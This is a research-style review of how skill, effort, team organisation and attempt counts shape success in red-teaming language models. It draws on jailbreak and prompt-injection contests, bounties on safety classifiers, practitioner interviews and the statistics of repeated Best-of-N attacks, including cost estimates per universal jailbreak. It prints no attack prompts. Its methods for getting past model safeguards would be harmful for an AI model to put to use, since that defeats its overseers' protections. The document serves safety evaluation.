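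Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* gives separate rankings for the first three waves, and seven people made the top ten in all three. Waves 1 and 2 had seven top-ten names in common, waves 1 and 3 had eight, and waves 2 and 3 had nine.

If 2,000 entrants had equal chances, the expected overlap would be 0.05. That figure is too low, because many entrants probably tried a few attacks and left. But even if only 100 people competed seriously, the expected overlap would be one. The probability of seven or more would be below one in a million, so luck alone can't explain these rankings.

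But besides entrants, the waves also shared most of their models, so anything a participant learned about a model in the first week still helped in the third. Anyone who was free throughout March also had time for every wave.

The final ranking doesn't show how far apart the best participants were. Five people tied at 924 breaks, which is 44 scenarios times 21 models, so they had very probably run out of targets that counted. Gray Swan ranked the five by speed.

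### Fast attackers and busy ones

A second prize in the same contest helps to separate skill from time spent. Gray Swan paid $300 to the first person to break every scenario in a wave on a given model. The overall top ten won 59 of these 86 bounties. But three people who finished 60th, 73rd and 90th by total breaks won seven, five and six respectively, more than several members of the top ten. When they tried, they could complete a set of breaks before nearly everyone else, but they ranked below dozens of people who had covered more models and scenarios.

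A person's total number of breaks therefore partly measures how much work they did. The bounties measure skill better, but they also favored people who started as soon as a wave opened over those who started that evening.

The difficulty of the model also mattered. The three models with the lowest attack success rates were versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Four people, all in the overall top ten, won all twelve bounties on them, so the three fast participants lower in the ranking won none. In the second wave, the first complete set of breaks took 58 minutes on Mistral's Pixtral Large and almost 24 hours on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This fits FAR.AI's data, where an expert's advantage is easier to see when a target is hard enough to defeat most attacks. It could also simply be that few people were willing to keep going for a whole day.

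### Do winners succeed in other contests?

Success carried over less to a different kind of contest. Gray Swan's *Harmful AI Assistant Leaderboard* covers an earlier competition in which participants jailbroke five chat models to get help with harmful tasks. Only one person was in the top ten of both contests. This is weak evidence that success carries over, because with 500 equally skilled entrants there would be an 18% chance of at least one repeat by luck.

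The longer lists overlap more. Of the 20 prize-winners for total breaks in the earlier contest, 11 reached the top 100 of the agent contest. If all 20 had entered and 2,000 people had competed with equal chances, the expected number would be one. With only 300 serious competitors, it would be about seven, and 11 would be much less surprising. At least two of the other nine entered the agent contest, since they won other prizes there, but some of the rest may not have.

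Prize money gives another rough check. Gray Swan (2025) published what each of the top ten earned from the agent contest, and in mid-2025 its site listed the people with the highest total winnings across all its contests. Eight of the top ten from the agent contest were also on that list.

| Rank in agent contest | Winnings from agent contest | Total winnings | Won elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,332 | $7,997 | $665 |
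| 2 | $5,914 | $10,870 | $4,956 |
| 3 | $6,740 | $9,516 | $2,776 |
| 4 | $9,262 | $9,483 | $221 |
| 5 | $3,659 | $4,667 | $1,008 |
| 6 | $6,436 | $6,448 | $12 |
| 7 | $2,932 | $7,112 | $4,180 |
| 10 | $5,205 | $7,253 | $2,048 |

Four of the eight had won more than $2,000 in other contests, so their success was not confined to one format. Two had won almost nothing elsewhere, perhaps because they had hardly entered any other contests. The person with the second-highest total winnings finished only 36th in the agent contest. General ability probably gets people into the upper ranks of most contests, and more specific knowledge or more time probably decides who wins a particular one.

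### Who makes the attempts

A small group also made most of the successful breaks. The final top 100 in the agent contest, about 5% of entrants, made 45,772. Gray Swan's totals for the individual models add up to 62,137, so the top 100 made about 74% of them. The average entrant had about 31 breaks, while those leading the contest had 924 each.

A later contest suggests that a few people can account for most successful attacks because they make more attempts, even if they aren't far more skilled than everyone else. Its 464 participants planted hidden instructions for AI agents to find. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top 50 participants made about 88% of the successful attacks and about 88% of the attempts.

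Their success rate per attempt was therefore about the same as everyone else's, roughly 3%. The 50 averaged about 4,800 attempts each, while the other 414 averaged about 80. This 60-fold difference in effort is enough to explain the whole difference in successes.

Dziemian and colleagues take the concentration as a sign that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. They may still be right, because the 50 people with the most attempts may not be exactly the 50 with the most successes. Strong attackers may also have spent more of their time on hard models, which would lower their success rate. Attack success ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a skilled person working mainly on Claude could look worse than a beginner working on Gemini. A fair comparison would need each person's success rate on each model.

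Effort can be this concentrated even without prizes. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks by paid crowdworkers, who had no leaderboard. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, a distribution that looks much like that of the 2026 contest.

Successes are also not independent. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and described five. In four of them, every attack came from a single participant. The largest group had 63 attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Finding that template may have taken unusual skill or luck, but reusing it took little of either. A participant's high score may therefore come from one good idea, and the number of successes is weak evidence of whether they could find another.

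### Four winners out of 339

Success was much rarer when Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of its Constitutional Classifiers in February 2025. Participants had to get a guarded model to answer questions about chemical weapons across eight levels. Anthropic counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, which it estimated took 3,700 hours in total. Four people passed all eight levels. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic called borderline universal.

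Two competent-looking teams could therefore report opposite results on this system. If each participant's result would have been the same in any group, a team of ten drawn at random from the 339 would have had only about an 11% chance of including any of the four who passed all the levels, and about a 3% chance of including the one with the clear universal jailbreak. Nearly nine in ten such teams would have wrongly reported that nobody could pass all the levels.

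Real red teams aren't picked at random, and their members can share what they learn. The calculation also assumes that a person's chance of success is fixed, but the four who succeeded may just have worked longest. The average participant spent about 11 hours, but that figure doesn't show how the hours were distributed.

An earlier bounty had a different result after a similar number of hours. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. That prototype refused many more harmless requests, which made it harder to jailbreak but also less useful. The lack of winners therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the participants were less skilled.

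### Does automation make people succeed?

None of these contests shows how well people do with their own tools, and the agent contest banned automation. On Crucible, a free practice site from the security company Dreadnode, users try to extract a secret from a protected model or take control of it, either through a chat window or with their own software. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 Crucible users on 30 challenges in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025).

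Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Only 3% to 5% of users automated anything. The comparison counts each user's work on each challenge as one case, and only 347 cases involved automation.

The difference is large, but it doesn't show that automation caused the extra success. People who write software to attack a model are likely to be better programmers, and they may know more about models too. They are also more committed, since writing an attack program takes effort, while the manual failures include anyone who tries five prompts out of curiosity and leaves.

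How Mulla and colleagues identified automation adds to this problem. Their first set of rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A trained classifier and language models then sorted the less obvious sessions, and the number of requests was the classifier's strongest predictor. The automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and the manual ones averaged eight. The comparison is therefore largely between people who made hundreds of attempts and people who made a few.

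Easier challenges probably don't explain why users who automated succeeded more often. Judging by the published rates for each challenge, manual users would still have succeeded about 48% of the time if they had attempted the same mix of challenges as automated users. Automation also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although on several of these only one or two people used it.

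The data may understate automation's benefit in some cases. Users who combined automated and manual sessions succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated, but some of the first group had probably turned to automation because they were stuck. On one challenge, nobody who worked by hand succeeded, while nine of the roughly 16 people who automated did. On the challenge users found hardest, however, automation barely helped. The success rate was 6% with automation and 4% without it.

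A proper test would give a randomly chosen half of the users a ready-made tool and give everyone the same amount of time. If the gap between automated and manual users remained, the tool would explain it. If the gap mostly disappeared, the difference in the logs would have come mainly from the kind of people who choose to automate.

### A tournament between university teams

Contests rarely compare whole teams with similar resources. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes one that came close. Amazon selected and funded ten university teams, each of which built either an automated red-teaming system or a safe coding assistant. The red-teaming systems then attacked the coding assistants in a series of tournaments, so the attackers had the same kind of task and the same opponents. The remaining differences were mostly in the teams' designs and how well they carried them out.

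*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacking system from NOVA University of Lisbon. The system first probed each defender with different attacks. AI judges scored the replies, and a planner used the scores to choose what to try next. Choosing well mattered because the defenders had different weaknesses. In the team's tests on public models, one type of attack, meant to elicit harmful code, worked 77.5% of the time on Amazon's Nova Pro and 57.5% on a small Llama model. Another, meant to elicit harmful explanations, worked 44.5% of the time on Nova Pro and 85% on Llama.

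The planner's performance depended on the accuracy of its judges. The team compared several judges on the same labelled code examples, about 59% of which were malicious. Based on the error rates that Horal and colleagues published, one judge must have flagged about 93% of the examples and another about 50%. The first caught nearly all the malicious code but raised so many false alarms that almost every attack would have seemed to work. The second missed a quarter of the real successes, but the team used it in the tournaments because false alarms would have misled the planner.

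A team that scores its attempts with a poor judge may therefore waste turns on attacks that don't work, even if it has better ones available. If the organisers use a poor judge, they may rank the teams wrongly. The judges that the Lisbon team tried for harmful explanations found between 27% and 77% of the real cases. Scoring a tournament with the worst of these would have lowered the rank of any team that specialised in explanations, while a team that specialised in code could have kept its points.

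Judging attacks is therefore a separate skill, at least for teams that build automated attackers. The contest for individuals removed most of this difference between entrants by giving them instant feedback from a shared set of AI judges, with government experts to hear appeals. A red team working alone has to supply its own judge.

### Who enters, and what the prizes reward

All these results come from people who chose to take part. Those who did well in one contest had more reason to enter the next, and those who did badly may not have returned. On Crucible, 41.1% of users didn't solve a single challenge, and half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer. Comparing the winners with this group overstates how much skill matters, because many of the losers hardly tried.

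Prizes also shape effort. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, the rules page for the 2025 contest, lists $45,000 to be split among contestants in proportion to their breaks. An easy break on a weak model earned as much as a hard one on a strong model, so people who wanted the money had good reason to start with the weak models. Another $5,000 went to the first 50 newcomers to score a break, which probably brought in beginners who stopped after one success. The top ten also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI, which would matter most to people who wanted to do this work professionally.

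Other organisers used different scoring rules. Microsoft's contest gave extra points for speed and for beating levels that most other teams failed, according to *Announcing the Winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025). The human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. The same person could do well under one of these systems and poorly under another.

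Spam distorts the totals further. A participant can submit hundreds of slight variations of an attack, and each failure lowers the average success rate as much as the failure of a carefully built attack. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one changed word still counted as new. They found no good way to correct for participants who repeated one strategy many times, so they left those attempts in.

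Better data should be possible now that these contests recur. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's hidden-instruction contest between late 2025 and August 2026. The company launched a $300,000 challenge for people of all backgrounds in October, according to its *Latest News*. If Gray Swan published each participant's hours, attempts and results by model and round, anyone could check whether the repeat winners succeed more often per hour or just work more hours.

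## Interviews with practitioners about skill and teamwork

Contest records show who won and how many attempts they made, but not how they chose what to try next. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski asked 28 people about this in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The group included machine-learning researchers, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

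The interviews averaged 57 minutes. The researchers also asked participants to share their screens and attack a model live, because skilled people often can't describe what they do. They then labelled passages in the transcripts and built an explanation from the labels. This method, called grounded theory, is good for discovering how people work, but it does not test whether one way of working is better than another. Inie and colleagues mostly avoided counting answers, and by "most" they mean more than 14 of the 28 participants.

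### Intuition and curiosity

One participant said much of the work was making snap judgments about which techniques would succeed. Another rejected the comparison to a toolbox because people usually know what their tools do. Inie and colleagues conclude that the work requires intuition and experience. FAR.AI's red-teamer, who did well partly by leaving out weak components, probably relied on the same kind of knowledge.

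Participants also described a lot of blind trial and error, so some of what they call intuition may be memory of many earlier attempts. If so, part of an expert's skill comes from effort spent on previous targets, which a count of hours on the current target doesn't include.

Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity, for fun or because they worried about the harm the models could do. One described a trance of trial and error in which they could spend an hour or two without intending to. Two equally knowledgeable people could therefore make very different numbers of attempts because one enjoys it more. Researchers can't tell from the logs of contests and practice sites whether the people who gave up early were bored, busy or out of ideas.

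These habits suited weak targets. Most participants outside professional red teams spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and one professional could not think of a time their team had failed. In Anthropic's first bounty for its classifiers, however, experience was clearly not enough. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company invited 405 people and asked applicants how experienced they were. Most had jailbroken models before, and some were full-time bounty hunters, but none found a universal jailbreak. The applicants answered before they knew how they would do, so hindsight can't have influenced their answers.

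### Shared attacks and missing notes

Inie and colleagues call jailbreaking a team effort, although most of their participants didn't belong to a formal team. Participants found prompts on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack and modified them. One thought the active group on Twitter had at most a dozen people. Even a professional red team that began with an academic framework started over by doing what Twitter users had been doing for months, then built its own tools from there.

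A person's success therefore depends partly on who they know. An equally able newcomer outside these groups would have to figure out much more alone. But openness also helped the developers, and participants saw attacks stop working from week to week during the study.

Non-disclosure agreements now keep some of the most valuable jailbreaks secret, so what a tester can learn from immediate colleagues probably matters more. That would favour long-standing teams such as UK AISI's, though nobody has measured this effect.

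Most participants kept no organised record of their prompts or results, though many thought they should. They evidently didn't need good notes for an attack that took an afternoon, but notes probably matter more for one that takes a week, because a tester may forget what failed days earlier and try it again.

OpenAI asks its outside testers to document what they find. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a report commonly includes the exchange with the model, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating. This format helps OpenAI turn a finding into an automated test that it can repeat on later models. It is less useful to the testers, who also need a record of what didn't work.

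Microsoft's red team shares knowledge through software. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. The team's open-source tool, PyRIT, contains sets of prompts, automated attacks and programs that score the answers, so each tester can start from what others have already built. Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT helped the team find serious vulnerabilities faster, but they had no similar team working without it to compare against.

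### Domain experts beside jailbreakers

OpenAI chooses outside testers according to the risks it expects from a model. For GPT-4, it gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias mattered more. OpenAI's testers may be experts in attacking models or in a relevant subject. Ahmad and colleagues write that the right mix of education, age, location and languages also varies by model.

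Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that a language model can judge whether an answer contains hate speech, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. In several operations, they therefore asked specialists to assess answers that neither the team nor a model could evaluate. OpenAI expects that people will need to know more to judge the answers of more capable models.

This is a good argument for having specialists score the results, but it doesn't show that they find more jailbreaks. A biologist might even reduce a team's jailbreak count by rejecting answers that look dangerous but wouldn't work.

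Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based attacks, which use calculations on the model's internals to improve an input. Their most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in different parts of a product. In one operation, they found that an outdated video-processing component could give an attacker access to internal systems. A tester who knew only how to write prompts would probably have missed it, just as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent needed both software security and AI expertise. This is more direct evidence for mixed teams, but it concerns products with a lot of software around the model, so it may not apply to a chatbot that refuses to discuss pathogens.

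Teams that mix expert red-teamers with domain experts may be uncommon in published work. The later review by Feffer and colleagues lists four manual exercises that used expert red-teamers and nine that used domain experts, and only one exercise is on both lists. These categories are rough, since the review lists Anthropic's classifier bounty only under domain experts, though it included experienced jailbreakers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most red-teamers employed by companies have limited knowledge of fields such as linguistics, law and ethics.

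A tester's training may also affect how they attack. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build, reuse or evaluate collections of red-teaming prompts. The interviewees' disciplines influenced whether they saw red teaming as exploration or as classification. Someone who sees it as classification seems more likely to send a prepared set of prompts and count the failures, while someone who sees it as exploration would follow up on an interesting reply. Adaptive attacks have done much better than fixed ones, so this difference could lead equally skilled teams to different results, though the interviews don't establish that.

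### What managers allow

A skilled team may also fail because of how its organisation runs the work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. More than half had under a year's experience. One participant's team had four members who each monitored a separate list of keywords, and they discussed only what was on the lists. Dividing the work this way lets a team check more, but it could easily miss an attack that depends on combining two members' findings.

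Another participant, who worked for an outside contractor, recalled angry managers ordering the team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win. A log of attempts would show that the team stopped early, but not why. This is one person's account, and many participants tested for problems such as bias or harmful content in consumer products, so it doesn't show how often managers interfere with tests of frontier models. But it suggests that a red team may report no successful attacks because managers cut the test short, rather than because of the testers or the target.

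Of the 15 participants in the main round of interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they found poorly suited to their work. Microsoft had a better experience, perhaps because its testers built their own tool and could change it. Ren and colleagues also heard of a company that recruited particularly aggressive users and placed them among its professional testers.

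Time limits can affect what a team tries as well as how often. In the early exercises that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, some people with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so more complex risks may have gone untested. The researchers suggest that organisers explain how they chose the team, what incentives its members have and what it may overlook. This could help readers judge whether a failed test means much.

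### Pay and persistence

A few hours of jailbreaking may be fun, but few people will spend a week on failed attempts without pay. Contests offer prizes, but participants still bear most of the risk, since they may work for days and earn nothing. Anthropic reduced that risk by switching to hourly pay in its private Fable 5 bounty.

Job security may also affect how well red teams perform. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red teaming with jobs that carry similar psychological strain. It identifies insecure contracts, limited health benefits and a lack of open discussion as obstacles to protecting workers, and suggests that more secure work could also make red teaming more effective. That is plausible, but the paper focuses mainly on mental health, and Ahmad and colleagues likewise recommend fair pay to protect testers. Neither work shows that better-paid teams find more jailbreaks.

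### Which claims have experimental support

Interviews can identify possible causes, but they are poor evidence of how much each cause matters. If nine in ten successful jailbreakers describe themselves as persistent, persistence explains their success only if it was less common among those who failed. Inie and colleagues sought out expert users and had no comparison group of people who had tried and given up. One interviewee also helped analyse the data, which gave the team an insider's knowledge but made the analysis less independent.

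Published personal accounts have the same problem. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a winner's account of a contest at a large hacking convention. An account by someone who prepared just as carefully and lost would be at least as informative. Microsoft and OpenAI describe methods they chose themselves.

Some of what practitioners say agrees with experiments described earlier, although several of these used language models as the attackers.

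| Practitioners' claim | Evidence from outside the interviews |
|---|---|
| Experts know which attempts to skip | Supported by FAR.AI's test of one red-teamer and by the comparison of self-rated novices and experts |
| Adjusting to the target's replies helps | Strongly supported for automated attackers |
| Goals and instructions affect what testers find | Supported in simulations with language models |
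| Tools make people more successful | Mixed: users who automated did better on Crucible, but nobody assigned them to do so; help from ChatGPT made no significant difference in the novice-expert study |
| Domain experts help a team find more jailbreaks | No controlled test in these studies |
| Sharing notes and attacks helps | No controlled test in these studies |
| Time spent learning one target pays off | No controlled test with people in these studies |
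| Better pay or job security improves results | No controlled test in these studies |

The claims about individual technique thus have much better support than those about teams, partly because technique is easier to test. A researcher can run thousands of automated attacks overnight, while a comparison of teams needs many skilled people, who are scarce and expensive.

Contest organisers already have participants, so they could randomly assign volunteers to work alone or in groups of three, give half the groups a specialist in the subject, and compare successes per person-hour. They could also interview everyone before announcing the results, including those who quit in the first hour.

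## How the number of attempts changes the result

Automated attacks repeated thousands of times under the same conditions show how much an attacker can achieve through repetition alone. The results help estimate what a team would have found with more attempts, and how much evidence a long run of failures provides that a model resists attack.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an attacker keeps trying one harmful request, and each try works with probability *p*, whatever happened before. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

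1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and a 95% chance within 300.

Red teams usually attack many requests, though, and some are much easier than others. Suppose 10% of the requests have *p* = 0.1 and the other 90% have *p* = 0.0001. The average single-try success rate is about 1%. Putting that average into the formula gives 64% after 100 tries, but the true figure is about 11%:

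0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.100 + 0.009 = 0.109

| Tries per request | Success with these unequal requests | Success if every request had the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 6.6% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 10.9% | 63.7% |
| 1,000 | 18.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 66.9% | Practically 100% |

By 100 tries, the attacker has succeeded on nearly all the easy requests, and further tries on them add nothing. Whenever requests vary in difficulty, applying the formula to their average success rate therefore predicts too much success over repeated tries.

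A tester who measures each request separately can make the opposite mistake. After 100 tries each, about 99% of the hard requests will have no successes, and the tester may conclude that their success rate is zero. The forecast for 10,000 tries would then be about 11%, but the true figure is 67%.

Real attacks also depart from the simple formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test of strong prompt injections, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high. Later Claude models resist much better. In a Gray Swan test that The Decoder covers, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

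### The shape of the curve

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurements of repeated jailbreak attempts. The automated attack needed only black-box access and made up to 10,000 varied attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words. The attack succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The models tested are long out of date, so the way success rose with the number of attempts is now more useful than the rates themselves.

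If all the requests had been equally hard, a success rate of 41% after 100 tries would have passed 99% by 1,000. Instead, 22% of the requests still held after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues found that a power law described most of their results:

−ln(ASR) = *aN*⁻ᵇ

Here *N* is the number of tries, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model. The two Sonnet figures imply that *b* is about 0.28, so making ten times as many tries roughly halves −ln(ASR). If the curve continued, 100,000 tries would raise the success rate to only about 88%.

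The attempts also had to differ from each other. With 500 tries per request, varied attempts succeeded 3.5 times as often as repetition on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22 times as often on GPT-4o. Repetition helped least when the researchers set the model's randomness to zero, because the model then gave nearly the same answer every time. Using 100 harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that changing the randomness barely affected the average single-try success rate, except at the highest settings, but greatly changed how success rates were distributed across requests. Two systems with the same average single-try rate can therefore have very different rates after many tries, and the researchers warn against comparing single-try rates with many-try rates.

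Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained where the power law comes from. They found that the failure rate for each request in the Best-of-N data fell exponentially, as the simple formula predicts. The slower power law appears only in the average across requests, and only if enough requests have a tiny chance of success on each try. If the density of single-try success rates near zero is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹, the average failure rate after *k* attempts falls in proportion to *k*⁻ᵇ, and the reverse also holds. The hardest requests therefore determine how much a larger budget helps. The result for one small Llama model was consistent with this explanation. The attack broke every request within the budget, which left no group of very hard requests, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

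### Forecasts from small tests

A red team that can afford only 100 tries per request would like to know what an attacker could do with 1,000. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that single-try success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They estimate *b* from the number of successes on each request and then extrapolate from *n* tries to *N*:

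ASR after *N* tries = 1 − (1 − ASR after *n* tries) × (*n*/*N*)ᵇ

For example, if an attack succeeds on 60% of requests after 100 tries and *b* is 0.4, it should succeed on about 84% after 1,000.

The researchers tested this on two models with three attacks and two judges. When they used 100 tries to predict the success rate at 1,000, they were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The naive method, which treats each request's measured rate as exact, was off by 12.04 points and predicted too little success. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had also found that standard curve-fitting forecasts poorly when data are scarce. They recommend a similar statistical model and more tries on the harder problems, because giving every problem the same number of tries gives the least information about those.

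*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the power law has a fixed exponent. In tests on small open models, the exponent for the failure rate rose from about 0.1 after two tries to above 2 after several hundred. A forecast that holds the exponent constant would therefore underestimate success over many attempts. Hughes and colleagues had already found that their forecasts were too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

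Biroli replaces the beta distribution with a model in which the logarithm of a request's success rate is roughly normally distributed. Fitted on 100 tries, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2, while the method from Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 on one AI model and 1.9 on another. However, most of the experiments added noise to the target's internal representation of the request, which an outside attacker can't do. People who checked the successes reported by one automated judge on one of the AI models also considered only 14% of them harmful. Biroli's method was still more accurate with a stricter judge.

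Biroli also points out that a test set eventually runs out of hard requests. Once only the hardest one is left, the measured failure rate falls exponentially because it depends on a single *p*. A test with more requests would follow the slower curve for longer. If a model's safeguards seem to collapse after many attempts, the reason may therefore be that the test had too few requests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Anthropic researchers Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of prompts to forecast the risk from a much larger set of new ones. They measure the probability that each prompt elicits a harmful answer, even if the prompt has never produced one. They then extrapolate from the ten most dangerous prompts to the most dangerous one that a larger sample would contain. In tests with requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, they forecast from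 900 prompts to 90,000. In 86% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk.

A hundred failed jailbreaks can be informative if the tester knows how close each came to working. But Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model. A tester couldn't tell from a sample of amateurs' prompts what an expert might write after studying the refusals.

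### What zero successes prove

A team with no successes can still put an upper limit on its success rate. If each of *n* independent tries succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, since −ln(0.05) ≈ 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, *n* failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

The 2,000 failed submissions in Anthropic's private Fable 5 bounty imply, with 95% confidence, that the success rate per submission is at most about 0.15%. The public bounty's 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak, so the same bound for universal jailbreaks is about 0.003% per attempt.

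Even rates this low can make a success likely over thousands of attempts. At a rate of 0.15%, another 2,000 submissions would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Someone who initially considered every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would, after 2,000 failures, still expect about a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 2,000.

VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which limits its success rate there to no more than about 1.5%. That limit applies only to the conditions of the test. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attack succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

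Repetition also weakens the limit. If 100,000 attempts consist of 1,000 ideas, each submitted in 100 nearly identical versions that all succeed or fail together, the test contains only 1,000 independent tries. The upper limit is then 0.3%, a hundred times higher than if all 100,000 attempts had been independent. This matters for the public bounty, where many attempts were probably small variations of one another.

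Unskilled attempts have a similar effect. Suppose experts made 2,000 of the 100,000 attempts and people with no realistic chance made the rest. The experts' success rate could then be as high as 0.15%, because the other 98,000 failures are not evidence about it. If a contest organiser publishes only the total number of attempts, readers cannot work out the limit for the best attackers, which is the one that matters.

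An upper limit on the success rate can be even further off if it is based on ready-made attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that fixed templates succeeded against Fable 5 in 17 of 46,956 attempts (0.04%), while an adaptive search succeeded in 393 of 7,826 (5.02%). A team that made only 5,000 attempts with the fixed templates would have had about a 16% chance of seeing no success. If it saw none, it could have reported an upper limit of 0.06%, which is correct for those templates but about 80 times too low for the adaptive search.

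The comparison isn't quite fair, because each adaptive attempt is a search that sends several prompts, and its settings seem to allow about two dozen. Even if every attempt had used that many, the adaptive search would have succeeded about six times as often per prompt as the fixed templates. So the extra prompts probably explain much of the difference, but not all of it. The number of attempts is a poor guide to success even among attacks that Franco counted in the same way. A method that reworded each request once, without seeing any reply, also made 7,826 attempts on Fable 5 and succeeded only 33 times.

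### From attempts to dollars

Measuring spending avoids some of these problems, since a search that sends many prompts also costs more. For the best-known figures from FAR.AI's leaderboard tests, Timm and colleagues divided the total spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. It found 63 for Grok 4.5 at an average of about $58 each, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 18 at about $278 each, which implies roughly $5,000.

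An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and has to check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who takes candidates in random order. The attacker first tries each one on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. The attacker then tests each candidate that passes on 103 requests, and stops at the first one that proves universal. By a standard calculation, 103 is the smallest number of requests for which the test would wrongly accept a jailbreak with a true success rate of 75% only 5% of the time, and correctly accept one with a rate of 85% 80% of the time.

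The estimated cost is the product of four quantities:

cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor

The price per query depends on the length of the text and the developer's rates. The attacker uses 8 queries to screen each candidate and 95 more on each one that passes, for an average of 8 + 95*s* queries per candidate, where *s* is the share that pass the screen. If 5% pass, the average is about 13 queries, instead of the 103 needed to put every candidate through both stages. To get the number of candidates per success, FAR.AI divides the number of candidates by the sum of their estimated chances of passing both stages.

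| Estimate | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending divided by jailbreaks found | $58 | $278 |
| Attacker who screens first, median of five domains | $164 | $393 |
| Attacker who runs the full test on every candidate, median of five domains | $925 | $3,300 |

The last two rows use the same candidates and targets, and differ only in how the attacker organises the search. Screening made the search about six times cheaper against Grok and eight times cheaper against Gemini. Two teams with equal budgets and the same knowledge of jailbreaks could therefore get quite different results because one tests more efficiently.

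The redundancy factor raises the estimated cost when working jailbreaks are variations on one idea. FAR.AI measures this overlap by how many components each pair of jailbreaks shares. In the simplest case, with *m* equally good jailbreaks and an overlap of *r* between every pair, the factor is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Ten unrelated jailbreaks give a factor of 1. If every pair overlaps by half, the factor is 5.5, so the estimated cost is 5.5 times as high.

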